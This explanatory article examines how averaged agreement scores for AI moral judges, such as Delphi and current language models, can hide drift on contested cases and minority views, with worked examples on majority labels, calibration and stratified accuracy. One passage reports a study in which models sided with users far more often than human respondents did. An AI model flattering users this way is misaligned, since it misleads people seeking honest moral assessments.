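# How averaged agreement scores hide a moral judge's drift on minority views and contested cases

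## Moral judges and how they are scored against people

A moral judge is an AI system that gives moral verdicts intended to match those of a stated human population. Given an action or a situation, it answers that it is acceptable, wrong, or a matter of personal choice. (The phrase "LLM as a judge" usually refers instead to a language model that grades the output of other models.) To check a moral judge, researchers put the same situations to people and count how often the system and the people agree. Averaging over the whole test gives a single score, which makes it easy to compare systems or successive versions of one system.

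A judge's average agreement score can hold steady, or even rise, while its verdicts change on rare situations, questions that divide people, and minority views. This can happen because of who supplied the human answers, how researchers reduced those answers to one label per situation, and which situations they included in the average.

### Delphi

The best-known early moral judge is Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. It is now dated, but its design is simple and its makers documented the scoring closely. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that takes in a short text, either a bare action, a question or a statement to agree or disagree with, and returns a class and a brief phrase. For actions and questions, the classes are positive, negative and "discretionary", a neutral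 class for matters that are up to the individual. Delphi rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

To teach Delphi these verdicts, the team trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million moral judgments assembled from four existing datasets. The largest dataset drew its situations from sources such as the "Dear Abby" advice column and a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The team produced many of the 1.7 million judgments by rewording entries, turning statements into questions and combining actions with different contexts.

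The people who made the judgments were a narrower group than the word "commonsense" suggests. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes them as primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, and presents Delphi as a system for predicting the judgments of US participants. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) had already objected that nobody could reasonably expect such a model to do more than mimic the population that supplied its data. The definition of a moral judge therefore needs the words "a stated human population", because otherwise it is unclear whose judgments the verdicts should match.

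Jiang and colleagues reported an agreement figure of 92.8% for Delphi, which appears to be the mean of its scores on free-form answers (91.2%) and yes/no answers (94.3%). The same arithmetic reproduces the overall scores they gave for GPT-3, the language model they used for comparison. To get the two Delphi scores, they sampled 1,000 test cases, asked three crowdworkers per case whether Delphi's phrase was plausible, and took the majority vote. They did not collect the evaluators' age or gender, so nobody can break down the 92.8% by either.

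Delphi's scores vary more when its classes are compared with the Norm Bank labels. Its free-form answers matched the labels 80.4% of the time with three classes, and 93.5% after the team merged "discretionary" with "positive". The team merged them because the border between the two is blurred. Eating an apple, for example, could be called good or merely allowed. But 13 points of agreement depend on whether "this is good" and "this is up to you" count as the same answer. Merging also makes the test easier, since always giving the most common class would score 40.6% with three classes and 66.1% with two.

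Delphi's public demonstration drew more than four million queries, but Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide for everyday ethical decisions.

### Language models as moral judges

General-purpose language models now give moral verdicts on request, so few people would build a special system like Delphi to get one. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,000 prompts from public records of chatbot use and found that people increasingly handed over subjective personal questions, including normative judgments, between 2023 and 2026. Companies and institutions also use the models for work that involves moral judgment even when no one asks a moral question outright. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) lists content moderation, advice and education.

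Scoring methods have changed less than the systems being scored. Machidon and colleagues gave 500 short cases to three leading models of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and had three people rate each case. The models matched the raters' majority answer on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. The researchers call the majority answer a pragmatic point of comparison, not moral ground truth.

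An agreement percentage leaves out the direction of the disagreements. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which 11 models answered personal questions, including 2,000 based on Reddit posts by people asking whether they had been in the wrong. The models took the user's side 49% more often than human respondents did. Two judges could have the same agreement score even if one erred towards the user and the other against.

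### Five cases and ten raters

The table below uses invented numbers. A **case** is a situation or action that both the judge and human raters evaluate, and a **rater** is a person whose verdict on a case is recorded. Ten raters called each of five cases acceptable or wrong. The judge answered each case ten times, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and its verdict is the answer it gave more often.

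| Case | Raters: acceptable / wrong | Majority label | Consensus level | Judge's runs: acceptable / wrong | Judge's verdict | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a friend move house | 10 / 0 | acceptable | 1.0 | 10 / 0 | acceptable | 0.0 |
| Reading a partner's messages in secret | 2 / 8 | wrong | 0.8 | 0 / 10 | wrong | 0.2 |
| Telling a dying relative a comforting lie | 6 / 4 | acceptable | 0.6 | 10 / 0 | acceptable | 0.4 |
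| Keeping a $20 note found in the street | 4 / 6 | wrong | 0.6 | 7 / 3 | acceptable | 0.3 |
| Performing genocide if it creates jobs | 0 / 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 1 / 9 | wrong | 0.1 |

The **answer distribution** on a case is the share of raters who give each possible verdict. For the comforting lie, it is 0.6 acceptable and 0.4 wrong. The **majority label** is the most common human verdict, which many tests treat as the one right answer. The **consensus level** is the share of raters who give that verdict. With two possible verdicts, it ranges from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement).

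The number of raters limits how finely a study can measure consensus. Three raters choosing between two verdicts can only produce a consensus level of 2/3 or 1. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, any two raters agreed on 88.1% of final labels on average, which implies that all three agreed on roughly 82% of the cases. Ten raters are only slightly better, since a 6–4 split is compatible with a true population share anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.83, using a 95% confidence interval.

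Two scores follow from the table. **Pooled accuracy** is the share of all cases on which the judge's verdict equals the majority label:

pooled accuracy = (cases where the verdict equals the majority label) / (all cases) = 4/5 = 0.80

The only miss is the found money. The other score sets the two answer distributions side by side and leaves the majority label out of it. For each case, take the share of raters who say "acceptable", subtract the share of the judge's runs that say "acceptable", and ignore the sign. The **mean absolute difference** is the average of the results:

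mean absolute difference = (0.0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.20

A lower score is better. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used this score on 1,618 real dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum, with an average of 32 human verdicts each. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts on it. The best single models scored 0.25, meaning that on a typical dilemma their share of "acceptable" answers was 25 percentage points away from the human share.

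Other distance measures can replace the absolute difference, and **mean divergence** is the general name for any such distance averaged over cases. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) list several, including Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance, and argue that researchers should compare whole distributions when they ask which group of people a model resembles.

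The two scores can point to different errors. Pooled accuracy counts the comforting lie as a success and the found money as a failure, yet the judge is further from the raters on the lie (0.4) than on the money (0.3). Four in ten raters thought the lie was wrong, but the judge never gave that answer. Real models commonly have this fault. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that larger models align closely with people's aggregate preferences in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but express almost deterministic preferences where people's answers vary by degree. A judge that always gave the majority label on all five cases would have a perfect pooled accuracy of 1.0, but its mean absolute difference would still be 0.20, no better than that of the judge in the table.

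### Drift, and two things that resemble it

**Drift** is a change in the judge's verdicts, between versions or over time, that the represented people's views do not explain. Suppose an earlier version of the judge called the comforting lie acceptable in six runs out of ten, matching the share of raters who did, and the new version does so in all ten. If the raters' opinions have not changed, the judge has drifted. Pooled accuracy stays at 0.80, but the mean absolute difference rises from 0.12 to 0.20.

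People do change their minds, however, and a judge that follows them has not drifted. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports a May 2026 poll in which the acceptability of five out of 20 behaviours fell by between six and nine percentage points in a year. The share of people who found having a baby outside marriage acceptable fell nine points to 58%, according to Arnold (2026), in *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026*. A judge of American opinion whose "acceptable" share on that question fell from 67% to 58% over the same year would have followed a real change in opinion, while one that stayed at 67% would now be nine points too high. Distinguishing drift from a change in public opinion requires asking people again, because old ratings cannot show whether their views have changed.

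Chance can also make people's views or a judge's verdicts appear to change. The Gallup poll reached 1,001 adults, the Miami Herald reports. Between two simple random samples of that size, a difference of up to about four points can easily be luck, and survey weighting widens the margin somewhat. Gallup found the five falls statistically significant. A judge's verdicts can vary by chance from run to run. Suppose a judge would call the found money acceptable 70% of the time over a very long series. If it is tested in batches of ten runs, it will say "wrong" more often than "acceptable" in about one batch in twenty, and split evenly in about one in ten. Someone who tested one batch before an update and one after could therefore see the verdict flip even if the update had no effect on it.

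### Three kinds of judgment that an average can lose

Rare cases, contested cases and minority-held judgments are all at risk in an average, and they are easy to confuse.

A **rare case** is one that makes up a small part of what people ask a judge, or of what researchers test it on. It may or may not be controversial. The genocide case in the table comes from Jiang and colleagues, who give it as an example of the unusual queries on which Delphi made mistakes that humans rarely make. Trade-offs of this sort were under-represented in the Norm Bank. People would seldom ask about this case, though almost everyone would agree on the answer. An error on it would be serious, but would barely change the average in a test of several thousand cases.

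A **contested case** is one with a low consensus level, though the cutoff for "low" varies between studies. Contested cases can be familiar ones, such as abortion in the United States. In 2026, Gallup found that 49% of Americans call abortion morally acceptable, 41% call it morally wrong and 8% say that it depends. Among those who answered "acceptable" or "wrong", the consensus level is about 0.54. Whether a judge always answered "acceptable", which matches the majority label, or always answered "wrong", it would contradict tens of millions of people.

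A **minority-held judgment** is a verdict that fewer than half of the raters give on a case. Here the term describes an answer, whereas "rare" and "contested" describe a case. Every contested case has a large minority verdict, but many cases that nobody would call contested have a minority verdict too. For example, using birth control is an everyday matter, and 83% of Americans in the Gallup poll consider it acceptable, so at most 17% consider it wrong. That minority is small enough for the case to seem settled, and a judge that stopped giving the minority's answer would lose nothing in pooled accuracy.

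A minority view in the whole population may be the majority view in some part of it. Gallup found that 73% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans call abortion "acceptable", so a judge that always returns the national majority label, "acceptable", gives an answer that most Republicans don't share. Matching the national distribution does not guarantee a better result for each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with two equal-sized groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers reproduces the overall 50–50 split exactly but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

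## What majority labels remove before scoring

Researchers first average within each case, before anyone scores a judge. Once they reduce the raters' verdicts to a majority label, a case that split people 60 to 40 looks the same as one that split them 99 to 1.

A judge that drifts towards always giving the majority's answer, as in the comforting lie example, therefore keeps its pooled accuracy whether it has dropped a view held by 1% of people or by 40%. If the researchers published only the majority labels, nobody else can tell how widely held the dropped view was.

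Most research on this problem concerns toxic or offensive language, where people also judge by their values. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that moral values influence what people call offensive more strongly than region or culture does. A single label can hide much of this disagreement. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), five people rated each online comment on a five-point scale. Among the comments whose median rating was "not at all toxic", all five raters agreed on only 28%. However, a five-point scale gives people more ways to differ than a choice between two verdicts.

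### What three raters can show

Many datasets have only three raters per case. If a share *p* of the population holds the majority view and the raters are a random sample, all three agree with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³. When *p* is 0.9, this is 0.729 + 0.001 = 0.73, so the raters disagree 27% of the time. When *p* is 0.6, it is 0.216 + 0.064 = 0.28, so a case that divides the population 60 to 40 looks unanimous 28% of the time.

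| True consensus level | Panel of three looks unanimous | Panel of three splits | Label is the minority's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 27% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 72% | 35% |

On a 60/40 case, about one panel in three produces a label that most of the population would reject (last column). A judge that always gave the population's majority verdict would lose points on those cases, while a judge that gave the minority's verdict would gain points.

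These errors add up over a dataset. If 800 of 1,000 cases have a true consensus of 0.9 and the other 200 have a true consensus of 0.6, panels of three would split on about 216 of the first group and 144 of the second. Nine in ten people would therefore agree on each of 60% of the cases that looked contested. Another 56 of the 60/40 cases would look unanimous, and in about 13 of those all three raters would have given the minority's verdict. Larger panels reduce these errors, but slowly. Five raters are unanimous on a 60/40 case only 9% of the time, but their majority label is still the minority's verdict 32% of the time.

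### Benchmarks that leave contested cases out

Researchers often want test questions with clear answers, so contested cases may never reach the test. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) write that the examples in their ETHICS benchmark are not ambiguous moral dilemmas. The benchmark has more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowdworkers wrote short scenarios, several workers relabelled each one, and the team discarded examples with low agreement. The team also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and collected its data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

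Leaving out contested cases suited the purpose of ETHICS, which was to test whether language models had learned moral judgments that most people share. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong in ETHICS, even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. But a high score is evidence only about settled cases, so a judge could reverse its answer on mercy killing from one version to the next and get the same score both times.

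The filter also affects later work. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses ETHICS. It also reports that the Commonsense Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, includes reformatted commonsense examples from ETHICS. Delphi therefore learned partly from cases that had already passed an agreement filter.

A filter of this kind is also inaccurate with small panels. If the researchers with the 1,000 cases kept only the unanimous ones, they would discard 72% of the 60/40 cases and 27% of the 90/10 cases. The 56 contested cases that remained would look as settled as the rest.

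In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object to filtering because it hides views that a system's users still hold, while difficult cases keep arriving once the system is in use. Users may not notice the resulting errors. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences about shopping for a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were all 73% accurate, but people thought a classifier was more accurate when its mistakes fell on sentences that humans also found hard to sort. This result is only suggestive for moral judges, because someone on the losing side of a moral question may be quicker to notice an error than someone reading an unclear sentence about a jacket.

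### Scoring against individual raters

Gordon and colleagues proposed comparing a system's answer with each rater's answer instead of with the majority label. Raters sometimes misread a question or click the wrong button, so the method first tries to remove these errors by estimating each rater's stable answer. This is the answer they would give most often if they judged the same item many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers.

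1. Estimate how often raters depart from their stable answers. Some raters see the same item twice. If each answer departs from the stable one with probability *f*, a rater's two answers differ with probability *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2. Few items have enough repeats of their own, so the researchers pool items with similar levels of disagreement.
2. Correct each item's split. With two possible answers, a share *p* becomes (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*), and a negative result counts as zero.
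3. Draw about ten answers per item at random from the corrected split.
4. Score the system's one answer against all ten.

Gordon and colleagues applied this correction to 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had collected to train toxicity classifiers. On comments with a split close to 60/40, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *f* is about 0.176. The formula turns a 60/40 split into roughly 65/35. A 99/1 split becomes 100/0 if *f* exceeds 0.01. The correction therefore treats a very rare dissenting answer as a mistake and keeps most of a large minority.

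The main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A hypothetical classifier that always returned the majority label scored 1.0 against majority labels but 0.734 against individuals' labels. A real classifier of the time fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and the share of "toxic" answers it matched fell from 0.827 to 0.499. The drop was much smaller on tasks with little to disagree about. Against individuals' labels, the hypothetical classifier was still 91.1% accurate on photographs of everyday things and 99.7% on the meanings of ambiguous words, compared with 62.6% on whether news articles were credible.

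The classifiers are now outdated, but a better model would not raise the 0.734, because that figure depends on how much the raters disagreed. It also depends on how the raters' slips are estimated. A second method of estimating them gave 0.806, and making no correction gave 0.697. Gordon and colleagues also checked the correction on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times. It closed 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy based on those raters' most frequent answers.

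The method can also miss drift toward the majority view. Because the system gives one answer per item, it still scores best by giving the majority's. The adjusted score shows how many people disagree with those answers, but it would not fall if a judge that used to give the minority's answer in some runs stopped doing so.

Recent models also make more errors on contested items. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect judged whether it was sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, and two smaller models they had trained on majority labels. The models were wrong on 30–45% of the comments with disagreement and 9–23% of the unanimous ones.

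Part of that gap may come from the labels. When a panel of three splits on a comment that divides the wider population 60 to 40, the panel's majority label matches the population's minority verdict 40% of the time. A model that always gave the population's majority verdict would therefore be marked wrong on 40% of such comments.

The similar overall scores also hid errors in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 and the better of the two smaller models scored 0.771 on a scale that weights the sexist and non-sexist classes equally. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly erred by labeling comments sexist when the majority had not, often when the comments gave religious advice about modest dress. The smaller models tended to miss implicit sexism, such as remarks that prescribe a woman's role.

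### Confidence fitted to majority labels

A judge may attach a confidence to its verdict, and people may read that number as a sign of how settled the question is. A judge is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. On a contested case, "right" can mean matching the majority label or a randomly chosen rater. If people split 70 to 30 on a case, a judge that gives the majority verdict is always right in the first sense and right 70% of the time in the second.

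Engineers often correct a model's confidence after training by temperature scaling. They divide the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a single number, chosen to make its confidence fit a set of labelled cases. The division never changes which answer scores highest, so pooled accuracy stays the same.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested the effect of using majority votes as labels. Their artificial dataset had two clusters of clear items and one cluster on which 70% of raters would choose one answer and 30% another. Temperature scaling cut the average calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against answers drawn from the raters. Every item in the contested cluster had the same majority label, so the popular answer always counted as correct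 during fitting, which pushed the model's confidence in it towards 100%. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this error does not shrink, and typically grows, as raters disagree more.

The same problem appeared in real data on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 raters per item. After temperature scaling on majority labels, two models had calibration errors of 10.6% and 11.6%. Fitting the confidence to the raters' full answer distributions reduced the errors to 3.2% and 3.5%. Using one randomly chosen rater's answer per item worked just as well, with errors of 2.8% and 3.2%. Across many items on which raters split 70/30, about 30% of those single answers come from the minority, which is enough to expose the overconfidence. The remedy therefore doesn't require more ratings, as long as researchers keep individual answers.

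Taking the majority vote of more raters makes the problem worse. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) shows mathematically that a model fitted to majority votes learns roughly how often a panel's majority will choose a verdict, rather than how often one person will. If 60% of people favor a verdict, the majority chooses it 65% of the time with three raters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. Under the paper's assumptions, the fitted model's overconfidence grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters.

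The same analysis supports using majority votes when researchers have a mistaken model of how raters answer. In that case, a method that uses every individual answer may stop improving with more raters, while majority votes continue to locate the boundary between the two verdicts more precisely. Majority labels are a sound way to learn which verdict most raters favor, but they reveal little about the size of that majority.

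A model's own uncertainty does not replace the information about rater disagreement that majority labels remove. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra to guess how many of the three raters had called each comment sexist. On most of their test sets, it identified the contested comments no better than a simple model based only on which words a comment contains.

### Carelessness or real disagreement

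One defense of majority labels is that minority answers are mostly slips, and a vote is a sensible way to remove them. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. By the formula for stable answers, that implies a slip rate of about 15%. Even if everyone had the same stable view of every case, panels of three with that slip rate would split on 37.5% of cases, slightly more than the 34.1% that Bazaid and Zubiaga observed.

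But their raters were much more consistent than that. They scored between 95% and 100% on hidden check items with clear answers, and when 96 comments were repeated, they gave the same answer 93.4% of the time on average. Slips at that rate would split only about 10% of panels. This estimate is rough, because there were few repeated comments and raters may slip more often on hard ones, but it suggests that carelessness doesn't explain most of the observed splits.

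*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 language-inference items. Four people had answered the items and explained their answers in writing, then reviewed their own answers two months later. The odds of error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the others when an error meant a departure from the consensus, but somewhat lower when it meant an answer that the rater later rejected. The first result partly follows from the method, since the researchers used the raters' own answers to decide which items were ambiguous. The second is harder to explain by carelessness, because raters stood by their answers on the items where they departed most from the consensus.

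Experts disagree too. *Jury Learning* (2022) cites a study in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they examined.

If minority answers contain both slips and real disagreement, researchers need a way to tell them apart. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) offers a statistical model that uses information about raters' backgrounds. It assumes that each group of raters has its own true answer to each item. A rater either gives the group's answer or "spams", which here means departing from it, deliberately or not. The model estimates each group's answers and each rater's reliability together, so members of a minority who consistently agree with one another count as reliable. Older models such as MACE assume one true answer for everyone, so they treat a rater's repeated departures from the consensus as a sign of unreliability.

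Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, with five answers for each of 500 items. As they increased the share of items on which the groups differed, majority voting and the older models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of them, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. When the average spam rate rose from zero to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's answers fell by about four percentage points. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

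The simulation favours NUTMEG because the artificial raters behaved as NUTMEG assumes raters do. On real ratings of politeness, NUTMEG's labels helped a classifier predict each group's answers better than majority votes or the raw answers did. On ratings of offensiveness, they made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the offensiveness raters' disagreements did not follow group lines.

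The views of small minorities are especially hard to recover. With a spam rate of 10% and the groups disagreeing on a fifth of the items, NUTMEG needed five answers per item to recover the views of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy. For a 10% minority, it would have needed more than 15. Random assignment accounts for much of this, since a panel of five has nobody from a 10% minority 59% of the time, and a panel of 15 has nobody from it 21% of the time. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough raters from each group instead of just collecting more answers.

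Recruiting raters by group works only when researchers know which groups to look for, and people who share a moral view may have little else in common. NUTMEG also counts a rater who departs from their own group's usual answer as a spammer, even if the rater firmly holds that view.

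## How averaging over cases hides a large change

Even if a large, well-chosen panel had rated every case, so that every majority label was correct, researchers would still average a second time, over cases. That step alone can hide a large change in a judge, because people agree on most of the cases in a typical test and those cases make up most of the score.

### Pooled accuracy as a weighted sum

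A **stratum** is a subset of cases that researchers score separately. In the example below there are two. A case is contested if fewer than three in four raters give the most common verdict, and settled otherwise. Pooled accuracy is the accuracy in each stratum, weighted by that stratum's share of the cases and added up:

pooled accuracy = Σ (share of cases in stratum *s* × accuracy in stratum *s*)

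A hypothetical test has 900 settled cases and 100 contested ones. A judge that matches the majority label on 95% of the settled cases and 70% of the contested cases scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925. A new version of the judge matches the majority label on 50% of the contested cases, no better than tossing a coin.

| Version | Settled cases (900) | Contested cases (100) | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
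| Original | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| Worse on contested cases | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Also better on settled cases | 97.5% | 50% | 92.75% |

In the second row the pooled score falls by two points, which is easy to mistake for luck. The standard error of a difference is the typical size of its chance variation, and researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously. If they tested the two versions on separate random samples of 1,000 cases, the standard error would be about 1.25 points, so the pooled fall is only 1.6 standard errors. The contested stratum on its own falls by 20 points with a standard error of 6.8, or about three standard errors. Adding the 900 unchanged cases makes the fall ten times smaller but the noise only about five times smaller. (Testing both versions on the same cases gives a sharper comparison.)

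In the third row, the pooled score does not fall, because a gain of 2.5 points on the settled cases adds 2.25 points to it, slightly more than the loss on the contested cases subtracts. With nine settled cases for every contested one, each point gained on settled cases offsets nine points lost on contested cases. A pooled score of 92.5% is therefore compatible with any accuracy on the contested cases from 25% (if the judge makes no mistakes on settled cases) to 100% (if it gets 91.7% of settled cases right).

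Rare cases have even less weight. If ten of the 1,000 cases involved mass killing and a judge went from getting all ten right to getting all ten wrong, its pooled score would fall by one percentage point, which is less than one standard error.

Changes can cancel out within a stratum too. With two possible verdicts, a new version could correct all 75 of the original judge's mistakes and make 75 new ones. Its pooled accuracy would still be 92.5%, even though it reversed the original's verdict on 150 of the 1,000 cases.

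Test builders set these weights when they choose the cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. In such a test, a stratum's weight depends on how many of its cases the curators collected, and need not reflect how often people face those cases or how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

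### When the mix of cases changes

A pooled score can also rise when the judge has not changed. If the contested share of the test falls from 10% to 5%, the original judge, with its accuracy in each stratum unchanged, scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 93.75%, which is 1.25 points more than before.

To separate the two kinds of change, researchers can split each stratum's contribution in two:

change in contribution = (average share × change in accuracy) + (average accuracy × change in share)

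Here "average" means the midpoint of the old and new values. Summing the first term over all strata gives the change within strata, and summing the second gives the effect of the mix. The two sums add up exactly to the change in the pooled score.

Suppose the judge's accuracy on contested cases falls from 70% to 50% while their share of the test falls from 10% to 5%, and its accuracy on settled cases stays at 95%. Using the averages of the before and after values, the drop in accuracy lowers the pooled score by 0.075 × 20 = 1.5 points, and the change in mix raises it by 0.05 × (95 − 60) = 1.75 points. The pooled score therefore rises by 0.25 points, to 92.75%. This is the same score as in the last row of the table, although here the judge did not improve on either kind of case.

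The mix of cases can change without anyone intending to raise the judge's score. Researchers may revise a test and drop the questions that drew complaints, many of which will be contested. They may also start filtering for agreement. In the earlier example with panels of three, keeping only the unanimous cases would cut the share of 60/40 cases from 20% to about 9%. If a judge's accuracy stayed at 95% on the 90/10 cases and 70% on the 60/40 cases, its overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 92.8%.

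When researchers score a judge on real queries, the mix of cases also depends on what users ask that month. If users ask fewer contested questions, the judge does make fewer mistakes per question, but it has not become better at answering them. Giving each stratum the same share when scoring both versions of the judge removes the effect of the mix, but changes within strata can still cancel out in the average.

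### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Accuracy on one stratum can collapse in real data while the overall score barely moves. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, worked with HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The researchers trained the same small language model, BERT, in three ways:

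- on the majority label for each post;
- on the share of raters who chose each label;
- on individual raters' answers, with a separate output for each of 106 raters. The model's final answer came from averaging the 106 outputs.

The first and third methods had almost the same overall accuracy, 0.691 and 0.688. But on posts where the raters disagreed and the majority chose "offensive", accuracy fell from 0.454 with the first method to 0.245 with the third.

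The counts below follow from the published percentages and the size of each group, with the "normal" row worked out by subtraction. (Muhumuza and colleagues give the size of the test set as 1,892 posts, but their class counts add up to 1,924, which also fits their overall scores.)

| Posts in the test set | Number | Correct, trained on majority labels | Correct, trained on individual raters | Change |
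|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters unanimous | 974 | 780 | 805 | +25 |
| Disputed, majority label "hate speech" | 300 | 223 | 228 | +5 |
| Disputed, majority label "normal" | 278 | 158 | 199 | +41 |
| Disputed, majority label "offensive" | 372 | 169 | 91 | −78 |
| All | 1,924 | 1,330 | 1,323 | −7 |

The third method lost 78 correct answers on the disputed offensive posts and gained 71 elsewhere. By the same rough calculation as before, the fall on those posts is about six standard errors, while the fall in the overall score is about a fifth of one. Both methods were scored on the same posts, so the mix of posts doesn't explain either fall.

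The pattern of gains and losses suggests that the third model simply answered "offensive" less often. That label lies between the other two, so a model that gives it less often will do better on posts at either end. Averaging 106 outputs may have contributed, since, as Muhumuza and colleagues point out, averaging can remove minority predictions that the individual outputs had learned.

Also averaging over the three disputed groups would have hidden most of the fall. Accuracy on all 950 disputed posts fell 3.4 points, from 0.579 to 0.545, while accuracy on the offensive ones fell 21 points. The strata have to be fine enough to separate the cases that get worse from those that get better.

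Only part of the third model's drop in majority matches came from giving the minority's answer more often. On disputed posts, the share of its answers that matched a minority rater rose from 29.1% to 30.7%. By subtraction, the share that matched none of the three raters rose from about 13% to 15%.

The overall score also hid an improvement. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that the raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". The model trained on individual raters was wrong more often on these posts, but its average confidence when wrong was 0.495, compared with 0.710 for the model trained on majority labels.

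The raters had highlighted the words that led them to their label. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels for a post in this group, 58.2% had highlights that overlapped by at least half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The disagreement therefore does not look like careless reading. With only three raters per post, however, nobody can tell whether a particular 2–1 split reflects different standards or one rater's mistake.

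The experiment compares training methods, not successive versions of one system, so it is not a case of drift. It also deals with hate speech and uses a dated model. But a developer who replaced the first model with the third and checked only overall accuracy would have seen a difference of 0.3 points.

### Averaging distances between distributions

Mean divergence is also an average over cases, and how much a change on contested cases moves it depends on the distance measure.

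Suppose people split 70/30 on a case. The original judge's answers also split 70/30, but the new version always gives the majority's answer. There are several ways to measure the distance between 70/30 and 100/0.

The **absolute difference** is 1 − 0.7 = 0.30.

The **Kullback–Leibler divergence** compares two distributions *p* and *q* by adding up *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible answers. It depends on which distribution comes first. With the people first, it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0), which is infinite, because the judge gives no probability to an answer that 30% of people chose. With the judge first, the minority's answer contributes nothing, since the judge never gives it, and the result is ln(1/0.7) = 0.357 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

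The **Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, here 85/15, and averaging the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. The people's divergence from the midpoint is 0.072 and the judge's is 0.163, so the result is about 0.117 nats. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. Some studies instead report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.342 here.

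A hypothetical test combines 100 such contested cases with 900 settled ones. On each settled case, people split 95/5, the original judge's answers split 90/10, and the new version's split 96.5/3.5. The new version's split is therefore closer to people's on every settled case, but it no longer gives the minority's answer on any contested case.

| Measure | One contested case, new version | Mean over 1,000 cases, original | Mean over 1,000 cases, new version |
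|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 0.300 | 0.0450 | 0.0435 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.342 | 0.0609 | 0.0580 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.117 | 0.0041 | 0.0124 |
| Kullback–Leibler, judge first | 0.357 | 0.0186 | 0.0380 |
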